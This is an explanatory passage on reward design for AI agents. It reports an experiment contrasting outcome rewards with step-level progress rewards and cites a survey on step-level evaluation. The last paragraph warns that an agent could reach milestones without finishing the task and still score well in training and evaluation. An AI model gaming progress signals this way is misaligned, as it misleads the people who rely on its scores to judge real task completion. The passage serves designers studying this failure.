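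Wu and colleagues tested their condition on a task in which an agent has to identify a hidden target and can pay to consult tools that give uncertain evidence. The task is small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. Agents trained on outcomes behaved most like that policy, while agents rewarded for the immediate progress from each tool call behaved most like a rule that looks only one step ahead. As the researchers gave each action more credit for later progress, the agents switched from the one-step rule to the best policy when the weight on each further step was between 0.50 and 0.70. The condition held on all the test histories once the weight reached 0.95. A small language model given descriptions of the tools showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards.

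Nobody can calculate the best policy for a real task, so a designer has to look for violations by measuring final outcomes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that researchers increasingly use step-level signals for evaluation as well as for training. If the training and evaluation signals rest on the same assumptions about progress, an agent that reaches milestones without finishing the task could score well on both.
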